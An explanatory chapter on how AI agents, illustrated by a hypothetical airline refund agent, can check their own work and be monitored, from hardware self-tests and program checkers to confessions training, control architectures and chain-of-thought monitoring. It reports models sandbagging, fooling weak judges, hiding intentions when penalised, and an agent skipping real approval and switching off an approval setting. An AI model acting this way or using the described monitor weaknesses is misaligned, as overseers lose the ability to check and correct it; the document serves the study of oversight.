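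To find out, the airline can run the 14 requests again in the test system. If the agent gets them wrong there too, the test set was probably missing such cases, and the airline should add more like them. If the agent gets them right, it may have recognised the test, but an inconsistent agent would also get most of them right on a second attempt. The airline should run each request many times, both in the test system and in a copy of the live system that can't pay anyone. Only a difference between the two sets of runs would suggest that something about the test changes the agent's behaviour.

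## Can a system test itself?

Clerks can check only a sample of the refund agent's decisions, often after the customer has received an answer. A self-test can run on every request before the agent pays anything. Engineers have long built self-tests into hardware, where it is easiest to see what the tests detect and miss.

### Self-tests in hardware

A built-in self-test is extra circuitry or software that lets a machine test its own parts. On a computer chip, it typically feeds patterns of 0s and 1s into the circuits and compares the output with stored results. It can test circuits that have no connection to the outside. It can run when the machine starts up (a power-on self-test) or while it is working.

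Engineers measure how thorough such a test is by its fault coverage, the percentage of faults of a given type that it detects. A common type is the stuck-at fault, where a line in the circuit stays at 0 or 1 whatever signal arrives. Engineers simulate the chip with one line stuck at a time and see whether the test's output changes. A circuit with 5,000 lines has 10,000 possible stuck-at faults, so a test that detects 9,800 of them has 98 per cent coverage. But this figure doesn't show whether the test detects other types of fault, such as a mistake in the design. The testing circuitry can also fail.

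A watchdog timer checks that a program is still running. It counts down, and the program has to restart it before it reaches zero. If the program freezes, the timer runs out and triggers a response, such as switching off the motors and rebooting the computer. Space probes need watchdogs because nobody is there to reboot the computer by hand.

A watchdog detects when a program stops responding, but not when it gives a wrong answer. It would raise the alarm if the refund agent froze after cancelling a ticket and before issuing the refund, but not if the agent paid the wrong person, because the timer would still restart on schedule. Engineers can make a program restart the timer only after it passes other tests, but whether the watchdog catches a wrong answer then depends on how good those tests are.

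Intel's Pentium processor gave wrong answers of this kind in 1994. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) traces them to a table the chip used for division. A mathematical mistake had left out 16 entries, five of which could make a result slightly inaccurate. About one in 9 billion values triggered the bug, so by the rule of three, testers would have needed about 27 billion random divisions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Engineers who thought the chip would never use the missing entries had no reason to write a test for them.

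Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, recounts how a professor named Nicely found the bug. Along with unknown quantities, his program calculated some known ones as a check, such as the number of primes up to a given number. In June 1994 one of these disagreed with the published value. Nicely searched his 3,000 lines of code and found an unrelated bug in his compiler before he traced the error to the processor. His self-test worked because he compared its result with a number his computer had not produced.

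### Checking a single answer

Nicely could make this comparison only for values that someone had already published. *Reflections on the Pentium division bug* (Blum and Wasserman, 1996) suggests building checks into hardware and software that test each result as the machine produces it. For instance, a processor could check a division by multiplying the answer by the divisor, which does not use the division table.

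Manuel Blum had developed the theory behind such checks with Sampath Kannan in "Designing Programs That Check Their Work". *Lecture 10*, course notes from the University of California, Davis, gives Blum's definition. A checker must never raise an alarm about a program that is correct on every input. If the program gives a wrong answer to the input at hand, the checker must catch the error with very high probability. It doesn't have to establish whether the program is correct on other inputs.

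The standard example, due to Rūsiņš Freivalds, concerns matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose a program multiplies two matrices A and B, each with n rows and n columns, and returns S as the product. The checker works as follows:

1. It picks a column r of n random 0s and 1s.
2. It multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result.
3. It multiplies S by r.
4. If the two final columns differ, it rejects S. If they match, it can repeat the check with a new r.

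A correct product always passes, because A(Br) equals (AB)r. If a single entry of S is too large by 5, the checker rejects S when r has a 1 in the position that multiplies this entry, because the columns then differ by 5. Half the time r has a 0 there, so the error is multiplied by 0 and the checker misses it.

Each round misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2, even though several errors might cancel one another out. If we fix every digit of r except the one that multiplies a given wrong entry, changing that digit from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the columns in that row, so the difference can be zero for at most one of the two values. The probability that ten rounds all miss a wrong product is therefore at most 1/2¹⁰, or one in 1,024.

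Checking is also much less work than multiplying. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications, while ten rounds of checking take about 30 million. *Lecture 10* points out that code for faster methods can get complicated and so may have bugs. The check stays the same whichever method the program uses.

This is a different kind of evidence from a test score. A program that gets 99.9 per cent of test cases right may still have got this one wrong. The limit of one in 1,024 applies to any wrong product, however rare the fault that caused it, provided the program gives its answer before the checker picks r.

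### Correcting an answer with the same faulty program

Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld went further and showed that, for some functions, a program that is usually right can correct its own mistakes. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains the method. It works for linear functions, meaning those for which f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). For any number r, it follows that

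f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

Suppose a program should multiply numbers by 7 but always returns 85 for 7 × 12. The corrector picks a random r, say 30, and runs the program on 30 and on 12 + 30 = 42. It gets 210 and 294, and subtracts the first from the second to find the right answer, 84. This works even though the program is always wrong on 12, because the corrector runs it on other numbers.

The numbers have to wrap round at the top of their range, like hours on a clock, so that x + r is as random as r, as the course notes *SelfTestingCorrecting* explain. If the program is wrong on one input in 100, the subtraction is therefore wrong at most 2 per cent of the time. Repeating it with five different values of r and taking the most common answer reduces the chance of error to less than one in 12,000.

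The corrector relies on the program being right most of the time. To test this without a list of correct answers, a self-tester picks random pairs of inputs and checks whether f(x + y) equals f(x) + f(y). But a program that always returns zero passes this test, since 0 = 0 + 0. Warmbrand's guide therefore adds a test of neighbouring inputs. In the example, increasing the input by one should increase the answer by seven, so the program that always returns zero fails. Because consistent answers can still be wrong, the self-tester needs at least this much information about the right ones.

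Refund decisions have little structure of this kind. If the rules treat each ticket separately, the refund for a family of four should equal the sum of four individual refunds. An agent that fails this check has made a mistake somewhere, but passing it doesn't show that the agent's decisions are correct, because an agent that refuses every refund would also pass.

### When self-testing works

These methods work because checking an answer is easier than producing it, and because the check does not share the answer's errors. A second program for the same job meets neither condition well. Warmbrand warns that a common programming mistake in one program is likely to be in the other too. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's tester has to run faster than any correct program for the function, not counting its calls to the program under test, so it can't just compute the function again.

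Some answers are easier to check if the program supplies extra information. In *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn proposes that a program return this information, called a certificate, along with its answer so that users can easily check the answer. If the answer is wrong, no certificate should pass the check.

A language model that writes computer code can often meet both conditions by running the code against tests. Running a test is easier than writing the program, and a wrong result will show up even if the model predicted a right one. But if the model also writes the tests, the code and the tests may contain the same misunderstanding of the task. Code that passes every test can also fail on cases the tests don't cover.

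Formal mathematical proofs meet the conditions better. Although finding a proof may be very hard, a program such as Lean can check every step mechanically, but not whether the theorem matches what the user meant. Open-ended judgements mostly fail both conditions. Deciding whether a bereaved customer deserves an exception is no easier the second time, and a model that reviews its own decision relies on the same assumptions.

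### Models that prove their own answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues train models to produce certificates. A self-proving model gives an answer and then tries to convince a verifier that the answer is right. The verifier is a fairly simple program written by people, and it may ask the model questions, as in the interactive proofs that Shieber compared with the Turing test.

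The verifier must satisfy two conditions. Completeness requires that some honest prover can always convince it of a right answer, though a particular model may often fail to do so. Soundness requires that the verifier accept any wrong answer with at most a small probability s, whatever the model does, even if the model knows how the verifier works and has unlimited computing power. If the verifier accepts a proportion β of a model's answers, then at least a proportion β − s of all the model's answers are correct.

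To test the idea, Amit and colleagues trained small language models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the proof is the pair −1 and 3, because 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6. The verifier can check that 6 divides both numbers and that the sum equals 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide this sum, so none can be larger than 6. No proof exists for a wrong answer, so s is zero.

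The researchers tested the models on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
| Answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for convincing the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Proofs with their intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Someone who accepted only proven answers from the last model would get no wrong ones. The verifier would reject 4 per cent of its answers, including 2.6 per cent that were correct. If the refund agent worked like this, clerks would have to decide 80 of its 2,000 daily requests, and the airline could rely on the agent's decisions for the rest. The model trained only on answers is right more often, with two wrong answers in 1,000, but its user can't tell which ones are wrong.

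The main difficulty is finding a verifier. Amit and colleagues need one for each task, and so far they also have to train a separate model for each task. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) instead studies verifiers that are trained models. These could cover tasks for which nobody can write a verifier, but they are harder to prove sound than a short program.

A clerk could act as the verifier and question the agent about its decision. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) examines this case and notes that the classical theory assumes a verifier that performs every check exactly, whereas people make mistakes. Asking more questions may not help much. Ten rounds of Freivalds' check work so well because each round uses new random numbers, but a clerk who misunderstands the bereavement rule can misjudge the answers to ten questions for the same reason.

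For refunds, the agent's certificate could list the ticket number, the fare rule and the date of the request. An ordinary program would check all three against the airline's records and reject any payment that didn't match. This would catch an agent that cited a rule for a different type of ticket, but it would not settle whether a letter from a funeral director is adequate proof of a death.

### Models that judge and revise their own answers

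When no verifier exists, a developer can ask the model whether its answer is right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), researchers at Anthropic had models answer questions and then estimate the probability that each answer was true. The results were encouraging across a range of tasks, and they improved when a model saw many of its own attempts before judging one. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question. The models did this well, but their estimates were less well calibrated on new kinds of task. Later models were still badly overconfident on the airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used.

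In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied intrinsic self-correction, their term for a model reviewing its own reasoning without outside feedback. Models struggled to correct themselves and sometimes did worse after the review.

For example, suppose the refund agent gets 800 of 1,000 requests right. It then reviews its answers, repairing 30 per cent of the wrong ones and spoiling 10 per cent of the right ones. It gains 60 right answers and loses 80, so it ends with 780. To improve at 80 per cent accuracy, the agent has to repair wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it spoils right ones. This threshold rises with accuracy, reaching 99 times at 99 per cent.

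*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) challenges Huang and colleagues' conclusion, arguing that models can correct themselves if the instructions are unbiased and the deliberate randomness in the output is turned off. The experiments covered four models and six sets of questions, but the results have no error bars, so small gains could be due to chance.

More recent work examines whether models can correct errors while they are still writing out their reasoning. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tested this by inserting errors into models' reasoning and letting them continue. Even models without special training in reasoning could recover, sometimes without explicitly identifying the error, which is good evidence that models can correct some errors without help. But an inserted error may be easier for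 a model to detect than its own, because the model might never have made it. For example, if an agent relies on last year's fare rule as though it were still in force, nothing in its reasoning will contradict that rule.

A model might also favour its own work when it acts as a judge. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) cites experiments in which models recognised and favoured their own outputs, and the models that were better at recognising them favoured them more. Some of this preference may be justified, since a good model's answers often are better. Researchers can separate justified preference from bias fairly easily in mathematics, where they know the right answer. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) studies open-ended tasks, where this is harder.

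*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) finds that most of the measured favouritism arises from the judge's uncertainty. When the researchers repeated four well-known studies, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6 per cent of the apparent bias. After they allowed for this, half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant bias, though some evidence of bias remained.

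Suppose a judge model prefers its own wrong answer to another model's right one in 50 of 100 cases. If it also prefers a third model's wrong answers in 45 of the same cases, it mostly has trouble telling which answer is right, and favouritism could explain only the other five cases. The finding means that uncertainty accounts for much of models' apparent favouritism towards their own answers, but it doesn't make them better judges. An airline that asked its agent to review the agent's own hardest decisions would still be relying on a judge that has trouble with the same cases.

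### Training a model to report its own misconduct

A model may also knowingly break its instructions and produce an answer that looks fine. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to report this. After answering, the model is prompted for a confession, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a second model scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

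OpenAI trained a version of its model GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average across these tests, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model followed its instructions, so the share of violations it hid or missed was higher. It would be about 11 per cent if the model broke its instructions in 40 per cent of cases, and about 44 per cent if it broke them in 10 per cent.

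OpenAI used a weak judge for both answers and confessions to test whether the model would learn to fool the judge of its confessions as it does the judge of its answers. The model had to alternate between sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and the judge got worse at spotting wrong answers. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end they disclosed nearly all of these failures.

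Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this by arguing that the truth is easier to tell than an elaborate lie. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a programming problem honestly and a 50 per cent chance of tricking the scorer, tricking the scorer earns more reward on average. But when the model confesses, it can show how it tricked the scorer. If this convinces the judge more than half the time, honesty earns more reward than a lie that works half the time.

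A judge can verify one admitted fault much more easily than it can search an answer for every possible fault, which is the principle behind program checking. This advantage applies only to admissions, because the judge still has to search the whole answer to verify a report that everything went well.

In the follow-up tests, training made the model more likely to admit violations outright instead of saying it was unsure. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, in which the model had learned that its developer would not release it if it scored above 50 per cent. In that test, the model seemed to confess less after training. Barak and colleagues read the reports and found that most of the apparent misses were borderline cases, in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit.

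OpenAI tested its own model on a fairly small scale and presents the results as a proof of concept. When the model failed to confess, it was usually because it was confused or hadn't realised it had made a mistake, and this limit matters a great deal to the airline. Barak and colleagues add that a model may honestly answer the questions people ask but not those they "did not know to ask". Confessions could therefore help with an agent that knowingly skips a required document check to finish sooner, but they would do little about one that applies the wrong rule believing it is right.

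### What the refund agent can find out alone

The agent can detect some of its failures on its own, but detecting many others requires a record that it did not write.

| Failure | Can the agent detect it alone? | Outside record or check |
|---|---|---|
| It adds up a partial refund wrongly | Yes, by having a calculator redo the sum | None needed |
| It knowingly skips a document check | Often, if trained to report this | The log of its actions |
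| It freezes halfway through a claim | No | A watchdog timer |
| It misreads a date in a letter | Sometimes, by rereading it | The date in the booking |
| It cancels the wrong ticket | Sometimes, by rereading the request | The booking after the change |
| It applies an outdated fare rule | No | The current published rules |
| It accepts a skilfully forged death certificate | No | The register of deaths |

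Rereading a letter helps if the agent's misreadings are random. If each reading has an independent one in 100 chance of being wrong, two readings will both be wrong for one letter in 10,000 on average. But if a customer writes 03/05 for 3 May and the agent always takes it to mean 5 March, every reading will agree on the wrong date. An ordinary program can compare that date with the customer's flight booking and flag it if it doesn't fit.

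For a cancellation, the program can compare the ticket number in the customer's request with the one removed from the booking. It shouldn't rely on the agent's summary of the request, because an agent that confused two passengers may have written the wrong name there too.

The outdated fare rule is harder to catch because everything the agent can see is consistent. The airline could copy Nicely and have the agent decide 200 claims with known answers every night. But after each rule change, someone has to work out those answers again from the published rules, without using the agent's copy.

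## What can a monitor catch, and what does it miss?

An agent with an outdated copy of the fare rules can't find the mistake by checking its own work. A monitor, meaning a person or program that watches the system in use, has a better chance because it can compare the agent's decisions with records the agent doesn't have.

### Logs, alarms and blocks

Some monitors review logs after the event, some raise an alarm while the system is working, and some block an action before it takes effect.

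| Monitor | For the refund agent | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Log review | A clerk reads a sample of yesterday's decisions | Repeats of the mistake, and harm that hasn't happened yet |
| Alarm | A program alerts a clerk when several refunds go to one bank account | Whatever the clerk can stop or reverse in time |
| Block | A program holds each cancellation until it has matched the ticket number to the request | The action itself |

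All monitors need a visible signal, a rule for what is wrong, and time to act. A program that watches payments gets no signal from a wrongly refused refund, because the agent pays nothing. "Never refund more than the fare" is an easy rule to write, but no simple program can check whether the agent treats bereaved customers reasonably. The time available depends on the mistake as well as the monitor. A clerk who finds a wrongful cancellation in yesterday's log can restore a seat on next month's flight, but not on one that left last night.

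Blocking prevents the most harm, but it makes false alarms more disruptive. A false alarm in a log review wastes a few minutes of a clerk's time, while a wrongly blocked refund also keeps a customer waiting.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one in 10,000 of the agent's decisions is an improper refund, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of these while raising a false alarm on 1 per cent of proper decisions. In a million decisions, 100 are improper and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 proper ones. Only about one in 106 of its 10,094 alarms is real.

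If p is the share of decisions that are improper, d the share of those that the monitor catches, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)

When mistakes are this rare, catching more of them hardly changes the share of alarms that are real. Even if the monitor caught every improper refund, only one alarm in 101 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent, which is roughly the rate of improper refunds.

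The airline may be able to tolerate this. At 2,000 requests a day it gets about 20 alarms, and a clerk who needs three minutes for each can check them all in an hour. An airline with 100 times as many requests would need 12 or 13 full-time clerks to check its alarms.

Raising the threshold for an alarm reduces the clerk's work but lets more mistakes through. Suppose a higher threshold catches only 70 per cent of improper refunds, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. The clerk then gets about two alarms a day and saves 54 minutes, but the monitor misses one more improper refund every 20 days. At $400 each, these misses cost $20 a day, which is probably less than the clerk's time. If the mistakes were equally common but cost $5,000 each, the lower threshold would save $250 a day and be well worth the extra 54 minutes.

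The airline can also apply the monitor only where mistakes are more common. If one bereavement claim in 200 leads to an improper refund, about a third of the original monitor's alarms on those claims are correct.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model the company released in September, shows how much the threshold matters. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to AI agents, had Astra redo the last step of each in a simulation, and used a monitor to grade any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. The monitor gave about 7,400 tasks (13.6 per cent) a grade of 1 or 2, but only 34 a grade of 3 or more, few enough for a team to read in a day or two.

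Grade 4 is for actions that form part of a broader harmful plan. OpenAI says that, outside artificial tests of the monitor, every grade 4 alarm has been false. The calculation would lead us to expect this for something so rare. The alarm may still be worth keeping, because missing a real case could be very harmful.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

In "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001), the computer scientist Lui Sha described a way to block dangerous actions without trusting the system that proposes them. His design, Simplex, pairs a simple controller that engineers have verified with a complex one that performs well but can't be fully verified.

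*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces the idea with the example of sorting a list. A fast, unverified program sorts the list, but it can only rearrange the items, so it can't lose or alter any. A verified program checks that the result is in order, which takes much less work than sorting. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead.

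A computer flying an aircraft often can't tell whether a command is correct in this way. Simplex therefore asks whether the simple controller could still recover afterwards:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The switch predicts the state that the command would lead to.
3. If the simple controller could recover from that state, the switch allows the command.
4. Otherwise, the switch rejects the command and the simple controller takes over.

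Suppose a cart is moving towards a wall at 10 metres a second. The simple controller can only brake, slowing the cart by 5 metres a second every second. The cart's stopping distance is v² ÷ 2a, where v is its speed and a is the braking rate, which comes to 10 metres. The switch makes a decision every half second, and the cart travels 5 metres in that time.

When the cart is 16 metres from the wall, the complex controller issues a command to keep going. This would leave 11 metres, enough to stop, so the switch allows it. At 11 metres, the same command would leave only 6, so the switch rejects it and the simple controller stops the cart a metre from the wall. A switch that checked only the current state would allow the command at 11 metres and start braking too late.

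Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal controller is sophisticated flight software that performs well in a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses methods from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions that the secondary one can handle.

The complex controller can be unreliable, but engineers still have a good deal to verify. According to Sha, faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the switch or the simple controller, and the simple controller must work despite the faults engineers have planned for and run on time. However, Adhikary and Dey (2026) write in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* that existing methods of designing such a backup controller ignore the deadline for bringing the system back to safety.

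The switch also needs accurate information about the system's state. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes a laboratory of small cars that sometimes collided because the vision system misjudged their positions. After Crenshaw applied Simplex to the vision system, it reported the positions correctly at least 99 per cent of the time, and the cars stopped when their positions were uncertain. This is a large improvement, but in the remaining cases a switch could approve a dangerous command based on a wrong position.

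An airline can apply this idea by making the agent's actions easier to reverse. If the airline holds each cancelled seat for an hour, a monitor has an hour to find a mistaken cancellation.

### Shields for systems that learn

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, so it may do something dangerous before it learns not to. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) proposes a shield, a program that prevents unsafe actions during and after learning. Engineers write the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the tank never overflows". An algorithm then uses a simplified model of the environment to work out which actions could lead to a violation.

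Suppose a tank must stay below 100 litres, an open valve adds up to 2 litres a second, and the valve can't close for three seconds after opening. Opening it at 94 litres could bring the level to 100, so the shield forbids opening it at 94 litres or above. Below 94 litres, the shield allows the learning program any action. Unlike Simplex, which hands control to another controller, a shield can rule out one action and leave the program to choose among the rest.

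In the experiments, shielded programs performed at least as well as unshielded ones, and most learned better. This may be because a shield prevents many useless trials. But the shield needs at least an approximate model of when each action is unsafe, and engineers may not have one.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement. The shield uses a range for each probability, such as a 1 to 3 per cent chance that a valve sticks, and assumes the worst case within the ranges. The researchers prove that it allows every safe strategy and no unsafe ones. The proof applies to a real system only if the true probabilities lie within the ranges, and their methods for estimating the ranges from data guarantee this only with high probability.

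Simplex and shielding both need a precise definition of danger, such as "the cart hits the wall", because a program has to calculate whether an action could lead to that danger. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same point about AI systems in general: a guard can't detect an error without well-defined requirements.

The airline can define a few dangers precisely, such as cancelling a ticket whose number isn't on the customer's request form. But if the customer mentions the ticket only in a letter, the program needs a language model to read the letter, and that model might make the same mistake the agent did. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest putting simpler guards around any guard that uses AI. For example, a guard that allows only one cancellation per request would limit the damage without reading the letter.

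### People as monitors

When nobody can write a precise rule, companies often ask a person to watch. In "The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search" (1948), the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how long people can do this. The Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed signals. Mackworth had people spend two hours watching a pointer that moved round a blank dial one step a second, and press a key whenever it made a double jump. Within about half an hour, they were missing noticeably more of the jumps.

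Checking alarms is more varied work than watching a pointer, so Mackworth's half-hour figure may not apply to the clerk. But the clerk sees only about one real alarm every five days, along with 105 false ones, and may come to expect every alarm to be false. If the clerk recognises only 60 per cent of the real alarms, the monitor and the clerk together stop 57 per cent of improper refunds, although the monitor flags 95 per cent.

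The airline can measure how many mistakes the clerk catches by adding invented requests with known mistakes to the clerk's queue. At one a day, the airline would know within a few months. The clerk would also see mistakes more often, which might make it easier to stay alert.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that companies automate a job because a machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to check the machine's work. That person also has to take over when the machine fails, which tends to happen in the hardest cases, but gets less practice because the machine does the ordinary work. Bainbridge therefore argued that the most reliable automated systems may need the most investment in operator training. If an airline's clerks saw only the claims that the agent gets wrong, the airline would also have to give them ordinary claims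 to decide so that they stayed in practice.

Some AI agents ask a person to approve actions before taking them. This gives the person time to act, but the agent may not wait for a real answer. OpenAI's report on Astra describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated hacking exercises. Astra often asked the user for permission (81 per cent), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27 per cent). In OpenAI's own simulation, a user asked Astra to set up a program that would fix faulty code every hour. Astra gave the program more access than it needed and turned off the setting that required approval for each action. An airline should therefore build the approval step into its payment software, where the agent can't change it.

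### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's automated system was driving, with an operator behind the wheel to step in if it failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* quotes the board's finding that the operator was looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone.

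She had been operating the car for only about 19 minutes, so Mackworth's results don't explain her inattention well. The board partly blamed Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. Streetsblog USA reports that Uber had cut the number of operators from two to one per car five months earlier and had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking, so she had neither safeguard if her attention lapsed.

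The automated system's sensors detected Herzberg early enough for the system to react, 5.6 seconds before the impact, when a car at 40 miles an hour is about 100 metres away. But the system classified her first as a vehicle and then as several other things, and never predicted that she would cross its path. Fortune (2019) quotes the board's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", so the system's definition of danger was incomplete.

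Smart Cities Dive reports that the system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. The car was then about 21 metres away, and even hard braking on a dry road takes 20 to 25 metres at that speed. Uber had also programmed the system to wait one second before braking in an emergency, because it was worried about false alarms. The delay would have prevented some unnecessary stops, but here it left only about 0.2 seconds to brake.

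Uber later told the board that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is the company's own estimate, but it suggests a better rule would have helped more than a faster reaction at the last moment.

### Reading a model's reasoning

A monitor may be able to detect a language model's bad intention before the model acts on it. A second model can read the chain of thought that a reasoning model writes out as it works, and flag anything suspicious. Software can then block the action, replace it or send it to a person.

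*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning could work. First, hard tasks force models to write. Most language models are Transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers to produce each piece of text. Information can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through the text the model has written, so a long enough series of steps has to pass through that text. Second, models often write down their reasoning even when they don't need to. For example, models misled by instructions hidden on a web page have written sentences such as "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

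An airline would want to read such a sentence before its agent pays a refund. But Anthropic's experiments with hints showed that a model's written reasoning doesn't always include the real reason for a decision. Korbak and colleagues accept this and still recommend reading the reasoning, as an extra layer of protection. They warn that reasoning with nothing suspicious in it is poor evidence of safety when the model could have done the task without writing anything out.

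They also describe the method as fragile. A developer who rewards a model for reasoning that looks good may teach it to leave out anything incriminating. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising a model for writing down bad intentions didn't stop most of the misbehaviour and led the model to hide its intentions. So using a monitor to train a model can make the monitor less able to catch misbehaviour.

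### How well monitors read reasoning

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the model. If a model reasons honestly in French, a monitor that can't read French can't use that reasoning to predict the model's behaviour.

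They used three kinds of test in which they could work out the right answer:

- They gave the model a hint and asked the monitor whether it had influenced the answer.
- They set problems with only a few possible solutions and asked which one the model had used.
- They set tasks such as impossible coding problems, where a model that passes every check must have cheated, and asked whether it had.

Researchers can score a monitor by multiplying the share of real cases it catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. Guessing at random scores 0.25. Unlike the share of alarms that are real, this score doesn't depend on how common the misbehaviour is, so researchers can compare models that misbehave at different rates. But it doesn't show how many alarms will be false. The refund monitor would score 0.95 × 0.99, or 0.94, even though only one in 106 of its alarms is real.

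Monitors that saw only a model's reasoning did much better than those that saw only its actions and answers, and monitors that saw everything generally did best. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor, so a company can sometimes get similar performance and better monitoring from a smaller model that reasons for longer, though it costs more to run. Asking the model follow-up questions also helped. Guan and colleagues found that most models could be monitored fairly well, but not perfectly.

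*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an approach that takes fewer resources, in which a language model scores whether a reader can follow the reasoning and whether the reasoning contains the steps needed to reach the answer. These scores are useful for tracking changes between versions, but they don't directly measure whether a monitor would catch misbehaviour.

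### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra was substantially harder to monitor through its reasoning than earlier models. OpenAI used tests from Guan and colleagues' set, with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the monitor. Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, sometimes almost nothing, and its score mostly recovered when it wrote more.

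Longer reasoning largely closed the gap on the impossible coding tasks, but not on some others. For example, when a patient's stated opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions, its reasoning often gave a justification that seemed independent of that opinion. On the coding tasks, Astra was still harder to monitor than Sol when both models wrote equally little, partly because Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol more openly described bypassing the rule. OpenAI doesn't think Astra's wording was necessarily deliberate.

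Monitors that saw only a model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but this is only mildly encouraging. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and monitors caught Astra more often because it hid the figures less skilfully. Monitors that saw everything generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

Astra can also do more without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that it can complete half of such tasks when they take a person somewhere between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is imprecise because Astra solved nearly all the test tasks. This weakens the first reason for reading a model's reasoning, because a model can do a good deal of harm in a task of that length, and most refund decisions take a clerk only three minutes.

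Astra also has more control than Sol over how its reasoning looks. OpenAI asked models to follow instructions while they reasoned, such as using only lower-case letters. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) long, Astra complied 61 per cent of the time and Sol 16 per cent. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to keep things out of it, though this doesn't show that it does.

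OpenAI is still investigating the cause of this greater control. It is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the reasoning directly, and quite confident that changes to the model's design are not responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which can run information through the same layers repeatedly before writing anything. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried mainly that this precedent might lead other companies to extend the technique until people could no longer read models' reasoning at all.

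OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that it behaves better than Sol. In the simulation of 54,218 tasks, the monitor gave grades of 3 or more to 34 of Astra's actions and 73 of Sol's. But a monitor that reads Astra less well may also miss more of its misbehaviour. If the monitor had caught 90 per cent of Sol's serious misbehaviour and only 42 per cent of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved equally often. A drop that large seems unlikely, because many of the actions at this level, such as deleting data without permission, are visible without reading the reasoning. Some of the improvement is therefore probably real, though it may be smaller than the difference between these counts.

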